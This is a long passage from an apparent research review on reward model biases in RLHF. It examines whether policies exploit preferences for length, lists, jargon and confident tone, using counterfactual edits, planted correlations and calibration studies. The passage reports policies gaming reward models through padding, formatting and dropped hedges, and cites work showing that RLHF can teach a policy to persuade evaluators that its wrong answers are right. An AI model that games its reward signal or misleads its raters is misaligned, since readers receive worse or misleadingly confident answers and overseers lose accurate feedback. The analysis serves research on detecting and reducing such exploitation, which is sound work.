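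The objection weakens the causal account less than it weakens general claims about length bias. Premise 2 requires only that some way of lengthening an answer raises the score, even if length has no effect apart from density. Premise 3 requires that the same edit not improve the answer. If padding makes an answer less dense and the reward model reacts to that, the measurement should include the reaction, because a policy that pads gets the score for the whole edit.

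The edits worth testing are therefore the ones that policies make. A developer could compare a trained policy's answers with the reference policy's answers to the same prompts, identify what the longer answers add, insert that material into the reference policy's answers, and score them again. This test would probably never include tripled spaces. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because its writing is too different from the text that would trigger them.

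## Whether length and lists make a response better in themselves

A policy that pads its answers fails its users only if the padding doesn't improve the answers. To test premise 3, readers must therefore judge the quality of the same counterfactual pairs that the reward model scores. If readers and reward models saw different edits, the edits alone could explain why they disagreed.

### The same pairs for people and reward models

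In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, and the researchers used the RATE procedure to make one version of the answer with the feature and one without it.

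Three people judged each pair, choosing the better answer or calling a tie, and gave a reason. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited these judges through Prolific, a company that finds participants for paid online studies. Four reward models, all trained on 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, scored the same answers.

On average, the reward models scored the lengthened answer higher 60.1 percent of the time, but a majority of voters preferred it in only 33.7 percent of pairs. The reward models favored the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, and people did so about equally often.

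Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the choices with how much longer one answer was than the other. The correlation was 0.67 for the reward models and −0.09 for people, so the difference in length predicts a reward model's choice well but a person's hardly at all.

Among the other features, the reward models preferred answers with jargon 47.5 percent of the time, but people preferred them only 20.9 percent of the time. People chose answers that agreed with the user about half the time, and the reward models chose them slightly less often. The reward models preferred vague answers about 61 percent of the time, much more often than people did. The comparison for vagueness is the weakest, because three of the researchers cast the human votes themselves. In one of the paper's examples, the vague answer is also a bulleted list and the specific one is prose, so the reward models may sometimes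 have been responding to the bullets.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the same pairs. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness, and they chose the agreeable answer 75 to 85 percent of the time. Using AI judges instead of people would have produced a misleading result about premise 3 for length.

### How far to trust the votes

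With only 100 pairs, sampling error alone means the true figure for length could be anywhere from about 25 to 43 percent, which still excludes an even split.

Majority voting also exaggerates people's preferences. If every voter had a 39 percent chance of choosing the longer answer, and nobody called a tie, the majority would favor it in about 34 percent of pairs. The gap between a typical voter and the reward models would then be 21 points instead of 26. The paper's formula counts a pair for the longer answer only if the majority chose it, so some of the other pairs may be ties rather than wins for the shorter answer.

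The voters had passed Prolific's assessment for rating AI output, but they hadn't asked the questions themselves. They earned a dollar for a task of three or four minutes, so they had some reason to welcome answers that were quicker to read.

The rewrites are probably the biggest limitation. GPT-4o's first prompt was to respond in the most helpful way, so its answers were presumably long enough already. The next prompt was to make them longer without changing anything else, which is a request for padding. The result therefore applies to padding answers that are already long enough. People might well have welcomed the same number of extra words in a terse answer.

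The rewrites may also have changed more than length. In the paper's example, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and also replaces plain words with phrases like "muscular fortification". Voters disliked jargon even more than length. If the actual rewrites resembled this one, jargon accounts for some of the votes against the longer versions.

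### Where the preference for length came from

If human votes are the measure of quality, length fits premise 3. Padding an answer raised its score more often than not, but people usually did not prefer the padded version.

Premise 1 is harder to defend because it requires that longer answers won more often in the training data. In 2,500 of the Skywork pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found about the same correlation between length and the recorded choices as in their own experiment, where it was −0.09. They suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their data. That can't fully explain a preference for longer answers, because amplifying a slightly negative correlation would make a reward model prefer shorter ones.

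The correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues describe does not obviously help either, because it tends to lower the weight on length when chosen answers are not longer than rejected ones.

Premise 1 could still be true if the overall correlation combines two opposite ones. Suppose the longer answer is usually preferred on ordinary questions, while a short refusal is usually preferred on dangerous requests. These patterns could cancel out across the dataset. A reward model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart would still learn to favor length on ordinary questions, the kind Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their length test. Measuring the correlation separately for each kind of prompt would show whether this happened. If it didn't, the reward models' preference must have come from something other than these labels, perhaps the language models their developers started with.

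### Lists as a taste learned correctly

In the Skywork training data, when only one answer in a pair was a list, that answer won 65.5 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. People chose the structured version even more often when GPT-4o had tried to keep everything else the same. So people seem to prefer lists themselves, and no common cause is needed to explain why lists did well in the training data. By the standard of human votes, premise 3 is false for lists, and the reward models have learned what people like.

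The reward models chose structure 89.5 percent of the time after training on data where lists won 65.5 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that they exaggerated the labellers' taste for lists, because the two figures describe different kinds of pair. In ordinary pairs, a labeller who likes lists will often choose the plain answer because it is more accurate. In the edited pairs, the content is the same, so there is little else to go on. Suppose all the other differences between answers are normally distributed, and the labeller's liking for lists is strong enough that lists win 65.5 percent of ordinary pairs. If those other differences are half as large in the edited pairs, lists win 79 percent of them with the same liking.

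However, the agreement on lists is only a little higher than chance would produce. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on roughly 13 to 15 percent of the structure pairs, while two judges who each chose the structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, regardless of the question, would disagree on 19 percent. The reward models have therefore learned how often people like structure, but the experiment gives only modest evidence that they have learned which questions suit it.

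The paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error. But if the researchers used that instruction, the two answers may have differed in flattery as well as structure, or hardly in structure at all.

Some developers count good formatting as part of quality. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, told labellers to generally prefer answers whose paragraphs, lists or tables make them easier to read. Length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, although labellers could use it to choose between two otherwise equal answers. A reward model trained on these labels should give points to a helpful list, because its developers asked the labellers to reward it.

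### A faulty reward model or faulty labels

Votes alone can't show whether premise 3 is true, because people sometimes like things that do them no good. Any feature falls into one of three cases, and what is to blame when a policy overuses the feature depends on the case.

| Effect of the feature | Example | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| It is worthless, and readers can tell | A bread answer that restates the question before answering it | The reward model, if it rewards the feature anyway |
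| It helps on some prompts, or up to a point | Instructions for freezing a loaf, which only some people want | The reward model, if it ignores the prompt or goes past that point |
| People like it, but it does them no good | A persuasive explanation of why a wrong answer is right | The labels |

In the last row, a reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still train a policy to write worse responses, because the human label is a proxy for what would benefit the reader, and here that proxy fails. Length can belong in any of the three rows, depending on the question and on what the extra words contain.

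Recent votes support the first row. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 49,383 votes, collected up to June 2026, from people who talked to two anonymous chatbots and picked a winner. After adjustment for each chatbot's strength, a one-standard-deviation advantage in verbosity lowered the odds of winning by 4 percent, while the same advantage in achieving the user's goal raised them by 28 percent. Prolific concludes that people reward information rather than word count.

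Verbosity in these conversations was almost uncorrelated with achieving the goal (−0.02), which is another problem for premise 1. If wordier chatbots are no longer more useful, informativeness can't explain a correlation between length and preference in new data. But the study is observational, and a language model scored the conversations, so the verbosity scores may partly reflect a negative judgment of wordiness.

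### Questions that call for more words

Length mattered more in an older set of ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers on a 100-point scale. They compared only answers to the same prompt, which came from up to four chatbots. Length and formatting were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, such as factuality and creativity.

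The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long. Its results could plausibly differ from Prolific's votes because many questions need more than 57 words, while few need more than chatbots now write. If so, extra length helps up to a point that most chatbots have since passed. Neither study can confirm this, since neither changed the length of an answer.

Chen and colleagues also found that people differ in how much they value length. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A reward model that scores answers the same way for every user can't satisfy both groups.

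Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right weight on length depends on the question. Someone who wants a topic explained as if to a five-year-old will usually welcome a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. They worked mainly with WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and divided the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer answer. They then compared three reward models:

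| Reward model | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 64% | 62% |
| Odin, which separates length from quality and discards length | 45% | 39% | 58% |
| Bu and colleagues' method, which weights length according to the prompt | 30% | 47% | 63% |

The ordinary reward model clearly favors longer answers. But the table gives less support than it seems to for the idea that some questions call for length, because it groups comparisons by which answer won, not by what the question asked. A reward model that pays less attention to length will tend to do worse in the first column and better in the second, even if the question makes no difference. Odin's loss of accuracy shows that length helped predict the votes, but this could be due to any of the reasons length correlates with preference.

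In a later, more informative experiment in the same paper, Bu and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the new answers with those of the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. Odin's policy wrote answers about a fifth shorter. On questions where people had earlier chosen the longer answer, it won 26 percent of comparisons and lost 40 percent, while on the other questions it won 30 percent and lost 22 percent. People had voted on different answers to these questions, so the contrast suggests that the value of length depends partly on the question. But every percentage reported for the two groups is a multiple of two, which suggests that each had only 50 questions. A difference of this size could easily be chance, and GPT-4o is one of the language models whose judgments favor length more than people's do.

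### Pairs in which people chose the plainer answer

Liu and colleagues built their test set, Arena-StyleConflict, from single questions in English, unrelated to programming, on which an Arena user had picked a clear winner. They kept pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. The final set has 1,000 pairs of unedited answers. On average, the five reward models agreed with the voters on 33 percent of the pairs.

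The 50 percent that guessing would give isn't a fair standard for this low score, because the pairs were selected for an unusual result. Suppose users choose the longer answer in 67 percent of all such pairs, and chance alone determines which pairs go the other way. A second group of users voting on the selected pairs would then agree with the first votes only 33 percent of the time. Real voters would presumably agree more often, because some of the shorter answers must have been plainly superior. Without a second round of votes, we can't tell how much of the reward models' low score comes from bias and how much from the way the pairs were selected.

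In these pairs, people quite often choose the shorter and less formatted answer. This is consistent with length and formatting helping only on some prompts, and hard to reconcile with a general preference for either.

Liu and colleagues also tested the five reward models on RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark that doesn't select its pairs by users' votes. Each pair contains a better answer in a plain style and a worse one in a more elaborate style. The reward models chose the better answer in 26 percent of the pairs about general conversation, 32 percent about code, 41 percent about maths and 85 percent about safety. Inconsistent voters can't explain the low scores. In code and maths especially, where an answer can simply be wrong, the reward models were giving style too much weight.

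### When people like what does not help them

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) shows how length can mislead readers. Participants saw a language model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, one of the three models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

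Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the language model stated only how sure it was instead of explaining its answer.

Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, not votes, so we can only infer that these readers would also have chosen the longer explanation in a comparison. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) makes that more plausible. It found that adding an explanation tended to raise people's ratings of a response and their confidence in its answer. It also made them more likely to adopt the answer, whether or not it was correct. When the answer was wrong, participants who saw an explanation got the question right only 17.2 percent of the time, less often than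 those who saw none.

These explanations had some value, because they also led more people to accept correct answers. But a vote doesn't show which effect produced it. A labeller who can't check an answer will reward a convincing explanation of a wrong one, and a policy can learn to produce such explanations. Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can make a policy better at persuading evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

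To tell whether an error comes from the reward model or the labels, a researcher needs three measurements on each counterfactual pair: the reward model's scores, readers' votes, and an outcome that doesn't depend on what readers like. For factual questions, the outcome could be whether readers end up believing the right answer. The error is in the reward model if padding raises the score but not the votes, and in the labels if padding raises both but leaves readers no better informed.

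For lists, only the first two measurements exist. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that people choose structured answers, but not that people learn more from them. To test this directly, researchers could give some readers a list and others the same content in prose, then ask both groups questions about it. If the list readers did better, a policy that wrote more lists would be helping its users. Lists might also save readers time even if they didn't improve scores, and the same experiment could measure that.

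## What policies do with a length or formatting bias

Researchers wrote the padded answers that readers and reward models disagree about. Premise 4 is about what a policy writes when trained against a biased reward model, and whether it increases a feature such as length or formatting without increasing what normally produces that feature. Early work trained policies on ordinary preference data and measured how much of their gain came with longer answers. Later experiments planted a bias in the data, so the cause of the correlation was known.

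### Comparing answers of equal length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three kinds of preference data. Human judges provided the labels for WebGPT, and users' upvotes provided them for technical questions from Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a dialogue dataset, its creators prompted a language model for one good answer and one bad one, and labeled the answers according to the prompts. Mean response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

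The reward rose too. To see how much of the rise was due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the trained policy with the reference policy within each band. The average gain in reward within bands was 2 percent of the overall gain on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack Exchange.

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks, because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the reference policy's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the trained policy's answers averaged 120 tokens. The gain was much smaller, and 15 percent of it remained. On Stack Exchange, the reference policy already wrote close to the length limit, so the trained policy could gain less reward by writing more.

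This measure also can't test premise 4. In the length model, where reward depends only on length, the gain in reward disappears when answers of equal length are compared, whether the policy has padded its answers or made them more informative. The two cases differ in the quality of answers of equal length, but this comparison measured only reward. Growth in length can't test the premise either. Length and reward had a correlation of 0.72 among answers to the same WebGPT prompt, so even exact reweighting, which only selects among answers, would have made them longer.

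### Rewarding length and nothing else

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone. The reward was 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest at a target length they set by hand. As a proxy for quality, they had a panel of 12 prompted OpenAI models compare each policy's answers with the reference policy's on 500 prompts. The table gives the win rates, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

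| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the reference policy | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

By this measure, the learned reward was hardly better than the length reward. On WebGPT, it also led to answers almost twice as long, but adding more than 100 tokens per answer barely changed the win rate, even though the judges may favor length. This is fairly good evidence of exploitation, though the length-rewarded run had the advantage of a sensible target.

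The bottom row shows the effect of selection alone, since picking the longest of eight answers leaves the policy unchanged. On WebGPT and RLCD, this selection produced longer answers that the judges liked no better than ordinary ones. The policies trained on the length reward wrote shorter answers than the selected ones and did better with the judges. A bias toward length in the judges can't explain this difference, because it would have favored the longer answers.

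Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive text is improbable under the reference policy, so a policy that needs more words may incur a smaller penalty by describing things more fully than by repeating itself. Without the penalty, the lead over the reference policy halved on WebGPT and almost vanished on RLCD, which fits this explanation. The length model has a similar effect, but only if the reference policy's answers to a prompt differ in informativeness, and in that case picking the longest of eight should have helped too. Perhaps the judges like somewhat longer answers but not very long ones. Or perhaps training improved the answers at a given length, which would be the opposite of what premise 4 implies.

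### Padding or a different answer

The paper shows some answers from before and after PPO with the learned reward, and they don't look much like the padded bread answer. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the reference policy gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote seven sentences. It began with muscle control and brought in discomfort, safety and medical conditions, but ended by attributing staying in bed mostly to choice and comfort. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the reference policy chose paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then explained every option at length and wrongly stated that the magnetic force between the two metals pushes them apart.

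In both cases the policy gave a different answer, not a longer version of the old one. Premise 4 doesn't require the policy to keep the old answer, because a policy can also gain length by adding new claims that are irrelevant or false. But the change in answers does mean that edits which only repeat or reword an answer may be a poor model of what policies do. The new material was partly useful in the magnet example, but a few examples can't show how often it was useful.

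### Removing a correlation from the data

Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation between length and preference. The longer answer had won 56 percent of the pairs in WebGPT, 60 percent in Stack Exchange and 63 percent in RLCD. They discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference.

This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained against the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the reference policy, and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57 percent of comparisons. On RLCD, however, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the new reward model was only 53 percent accurate, barely above guessing.

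So the imbalance in the labels accounts for the longer answers on Stack Exchange but not for most of the bias on RLCD. Length may have been a proxy there for some other difference between good and bad answers, which balancing by length would not remove. PPO also doesn't lengthen answers under every reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, longer answers tended to score lower, and the policy's answers did not get longer.

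Balancing changes a correlation whose origin is unknown, and it also throws away data. Planting a correlation avoids both problems.

### Planting a preference for lists and bold type

Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained the format they wanted to study. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer was always labelled better than the same answer without the formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 more pairs of the same kind.

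Without planted pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51 percent of the time. This rose to 71.5 percent when planted pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, and to 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. For bold type, the rate was 57.5 percent without planted pairs, 61 percent at the smaller share and 88 percent at the larger. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so even the larger share is at most about 500 pairs.

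Policies then used the formats more often. In one test, Zhang and colleagues applied best-of-n to Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already formatted heavily. With a reward model biased toward bold type and lists, going from one sample to 256 raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8 to 51.9 percent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. DPO on the same model also raised both shares. Best-of-n and DPO with the reward model that had no planted pairs raised them too, but typically by less.

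A second set of runs started from a version of the model that rarely used bold type. Offline DPO labelled all its training answers at the start, while iterative DPO ran for three rounds and drew new answers from the updated policy each time. The last three columns give the percentage of problems solved in grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Policy | Bold type | Lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
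|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

Formatting increased greatly, while correctness rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. If quality means correctness, this is the pattern we would expect from exploitation, although there was no reason to expect bold type to improve arithmetic. The policies' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10 percent to between 21 and 33 percent. This is weak evidence that the answers improved, because the judge was GPT-4. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 preferred the bolded version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Adjusting for length doesn't correct for that preference.

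Three rounds of DPO made bold type common in the policy's answers, a change that best-of-n could not easily have produced. If 0.37 percent of the reference policy's answers contain bold type, a developer would need to draw at least 85 answers per prompt to have a 26.9 percent chance of selecting one, even if the reward model always scored bold answers highest.

The difference between offline and iterative DPO shows how a habit of using bold type can grow. The offline runs drew five answers per prompt. When 0.37 percent of answers contain bold type, only about 2 percent of these groups include such an answer, so the reward model can rarely favor one. At 4 percent, about the rate iterative DPO reached in its first round, almost a fifth of the groups do. Each round therefore produces more answers with bold type for the reward model to favor in the next round.

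Zhang and colleagues counted the answers that contained each format but did not compare their content with the reference policy's, so their results don't show whether the policy added bold type to answers it would have given anyway. It could easily have done so, since adding bold type doesn't require changing the words. But a list usually needs different sentences, and best-of-n picks a different answer by construction. The planted pairs don't explain the whole increase either. Two other groups had trained policies from the same starting model against reward models without these pairs, and those policies used lists in 49 and 57 percent of their answers.

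### Why so few pairs were enough

The deletions explain much of why just 0.7 percent of the data could produce a bias. Zhang and colleagues had removed every other pair with a list, so the planted pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists.

The linear analysis by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues makes this precise. When a feature is unrelated to the causal feature, its weight is proportional to μ_s/S_ss, the average difference in the feature between chosen and rejected answers divided by the average squared difference. Let a list count as 1 and its absence as 0. If planted pairs are a share p of the data and no other pair differs in this feature, both averages equal p. The ratio is then 1 however small p is. (In practice the bias still grew with p, presumably because training stopped after one pass through the data.)

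If 20 percent of the ordinary pairs also have a list on one side only, and lists win half of those pairs, then with p at 0.7 percent the ratio falls to about 0.7/20.7, or 3 percent of its former size. A few hundred planted pairs would then have little effect. These ordinary pairs are the reverse of the ties in the hotel experiment, where pairs of equally good answers with random labels reduced the weight on a useless feature.

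So the experiment shows that a reward model can easily pick up a bias toward a format that its other data hardly covers, but not that a small imbalance among thousands of ordinary lists would also create a bias.

### A fixed phrase as the planted feature

In Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs, the format decided the label, as if the labellers simply liked lists. The correlation therefore doesn't come from a common cause, and the experiment doesn't reproduce premise 1. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports a test that comes closer. The researchers took dialogues that people had already labelled and put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones, so the phrase can't have influenced the labellers.

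When only one answer in a training pair has the phrase, that answer is the chosen one 16 times out of 17. In the test data, the researchers added the phrase to 30 percent of both chosen and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered pairs chose correctly 59.2 percent of the time, versus 70.6 percent for one trained on the original pairs. On four other datasets, accuracy fell from 59.7 to 53.9 percent.

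These are large losses. If the researchers added the phrase to each test answer independently, 42 percent of the test pairs have it in only one answer. A reward model that always followed the phrase in those pairs and kept its accuracy of 70.6 percent on the rest would score about 62 percent. The actual model did slightly worse, so it may have followed the phrase nearly every time. A reward model that the researchers designed to separate such features from the reward lost only 1.7 points, so this reliance wasn't inevitable.

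The paper describes the result as robustness to sycophancy, but the test varies only a stock opening, not whether the answer agrees with the user. The result is evidence for premise 2 but not premise 4, because the test measures the accuracy of reward models, not how often a policy uses the phrase. A fixed opening would work very well for testing premise 4, because one could delete it from a trained policy's answers and check whether the remaining text resembles the reference policy's answers or has become worse.

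### Planted features and correct answers

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama policies of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted patterns and measured correctness separately. They tested nine kinds of pattern, each planted in either 10 or 90 percent of the training pairs. They used no separate reward model and trained with DPO, supervised fine-tuning (which only imitates the chosen answers) and KTO (which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad).

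The table shows mean accuracy over the three models for four of the patterns, first with 10 percent of pairs affected and then with 90 percent.

| Pattern in the chosen answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contains a word such as "the" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: the result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
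| Questions about a passage: contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a passage: is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Accuracy barely fell when the pattern, such as a word or a date, could appear alongside a correct answer. It collapsed only when the pattern replaced the answer, and that collapse was far worse under supervised fine-tuning than under DPO. One would expect accuracy to stay stable when a policy adds harmless decoration.

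We would also expect stable accuracy if the policy had ignored the pattern, and the paper doesn't report how often the trained models' answers contained it. Some of the patterns are also weak tests. Words like "the" appear in almost any worked solution, so a policy could hardly use them much more. A date is sometimes part of the correct answer, as in the printed example, where the question asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut. The study is therefore good evidence that planted correlations needn't damage correctness, but it provides little evidence about whether policies exploit them.

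### Errors that separate reward models share

An alternative to the causal account is that each reward model makes its own random errors, and training pushes the policy toward outputs that the model overrates by chance. Averaging several reward models should then help a great deal. If five models have independent errors of equal variance, their average error has a fifth of the variance of a single model's error.

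To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each language model, using the same preferences but different seeds.

Some errors were specific to one model. The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. So averaging their scores helped. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best of 64 chosen by a single large reward model beat the reference policy's summary 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when the average of five models chose. A bigger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, and it may have shared some of the smaller models'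 mistakes.

Averaging the reward models did not remove all their errors. In dialogue, a policy trained by reinforcement learning against the average of five reward models wrote lists in about half its answers. So did the policies trained against three of those models individually. In summarization, training against the average doubled the length of the summaries.

Errors specific to one reward model can't explain this, but the result doesn't entirely rule out regressional Goodhart. In the length model, the part of length unrelated to informativeness is a property of the response, so every reward model that uses length will make the same mistake. Averaging reward models removes the errors they don't share, but not this one.

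The lists don't fit premise 1 well. In the dialogue data, only about 8 percent of answers were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers, so Eisenstein and colleagues found no preference for lists that the reward models could have learned. Opposite preferences on different kinds of question could have cancelled out, or lists may have accompanied something else that the reward models favored, such as length. Eisenstein and colleagues' own explanation is that the policy moved far from the training data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. That would be extremal Goodhart. This explanation also fits the summaries, since people preferred slightly longer ones but the trained policy wrote much longer ones than were typical of the data.

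A third task produced the reverse effect. The reward measured only whether the source text supported a summary, and every policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong, so brevity probably did make them more accurate. They were also less informative, but the reward didn't measure that, so this kind of failure can happen without a spurious correlation.

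### What a planted correlation cannot show

When researchers plant a feature, they know why it correlates with preference and usually know that it is worthless. The design therefore makes premises 1 and 3 true, except that Zhang and colleagues deliberately make their version of premise 1 false. These are the premises most in doubt for natural length and lists. Longer answers often carry information, unlike a planted phrase, and people may like lists for good reason. So a policy that exploits a planted feature shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it produced the long answers and lists of ordinary chatbots.

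Planting can't rule out other origins either, because some policies formatted heavily without any planted pairs, and lists spread even though the preference data didn't favor them.

The planted correlations are also unusually strong. The answer with the stock phrase won 94 percent of the training pairs in which only one answer had it. Zhang and colleagues' formatted answers won every planted pair, with no difference in content to explain the label. In the natural datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 56 to 63 percent of the time and differed from the shorter one in many other ways.

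## Confident tone and its link to knowledge

Confident tone should suit the causal account better than length or lists, because the common cause of tone and correctness is easy to name. Someone who knows the answer is usually both right and sure of it, while someone who is guessing is more often wrong and, if honest, admits to some doubt. On the causal graph, arrows run from knowledge to both correctness and tone. Habit and instructions also affect tone. No arrow runs from tone to correctness, since adding "without question" to an answer doesn't change whether it is correct.

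For tone, the four premises become:

1. Confident answers win more comparisons because writers who know the answer are both right and confident.
2. Removing a hedge such as "I think", with the claim unchanged, raises the reward model's score.
3. Removing the hedge doesn't make the answer better.
4. Optimisation removes hedges without adding knowledge.

Premise 4 is plausible from the start, because tone, like formatting, is easier to change than content.

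### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

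Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and both get the same 60 right. Model A calls every answer certain. All its answers fall into one group, with 100 percent confidence and 60 percent accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4. Model B calls the 60 right answers certain and hedges on the 40 wrong ones. If readers take the hedge to mean a 30 percent chance of being right, its ECE is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

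A model that called every answer 60 percent certain would have an ECE of zero, but its readers couldn't tell which answers to check. So researchers often also report the AUC, which is the probability that a random right answer is stated with more confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Model B has an AUC of 1, and the other two models have 0.5.

In Pearl's notation, Model B has P(correct | certain) = 1 but P(correct | do(certain)) = 0.6, because deleting its hedges makes its 40 wrong answers sound certain. If a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts half a point for a hedge, Model B averages 0.4 and Model A averages 0.6, so training will push B toward A even though accuracy stays the same.

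Readers are worse off as a result. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a trivia game in which players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up. Under these rules, a player who relies on confident answers and looks up hedged ones would average 0.2 points per question with Model A and 0.6 with Model B.

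Real players behaved much like this. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97 percent of the time. Another group, which saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, averaged 76 percent in the miscalibrated rounds and 86 percent in the calibrated ones, so a few overconfident answers also made them worse at using accurate hedges.

Premise 3 holds if quality means correctness. But if quality means helping readers decide what to trust, a confident tone helps when the answer is right and harms when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found both effects. When hedges were placed on exactly the wrong answers a system gave, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59 to 34 percent. When the system chose where to hedge, it was less accurate, and acceptance of the right answers it hedged by mistake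 fell from 87 to 49 percent.

### How much tone reveals about current models

Real models are much closer to Model A than to Model B. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 percent, so tone carries some information. But 75.3 percent of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging predicted wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56.

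Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what deleting the hedges would do. The models got 60 percent of their unhedged answers right, which gives P(correct | unhedged). They got about 56 percent of all their attempted answers right, which gives P(correct | do(unhedged)) if deleting the hedges leaves the claims unchanged. The gap is four points, compared with 40 in the invented example.

Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weak form for these models' answers. Earlier training may have weakened the link between confident tone and knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained with RLHF did the opposite. The comparison wasn't controlled, and the models may have differed in other ways too.

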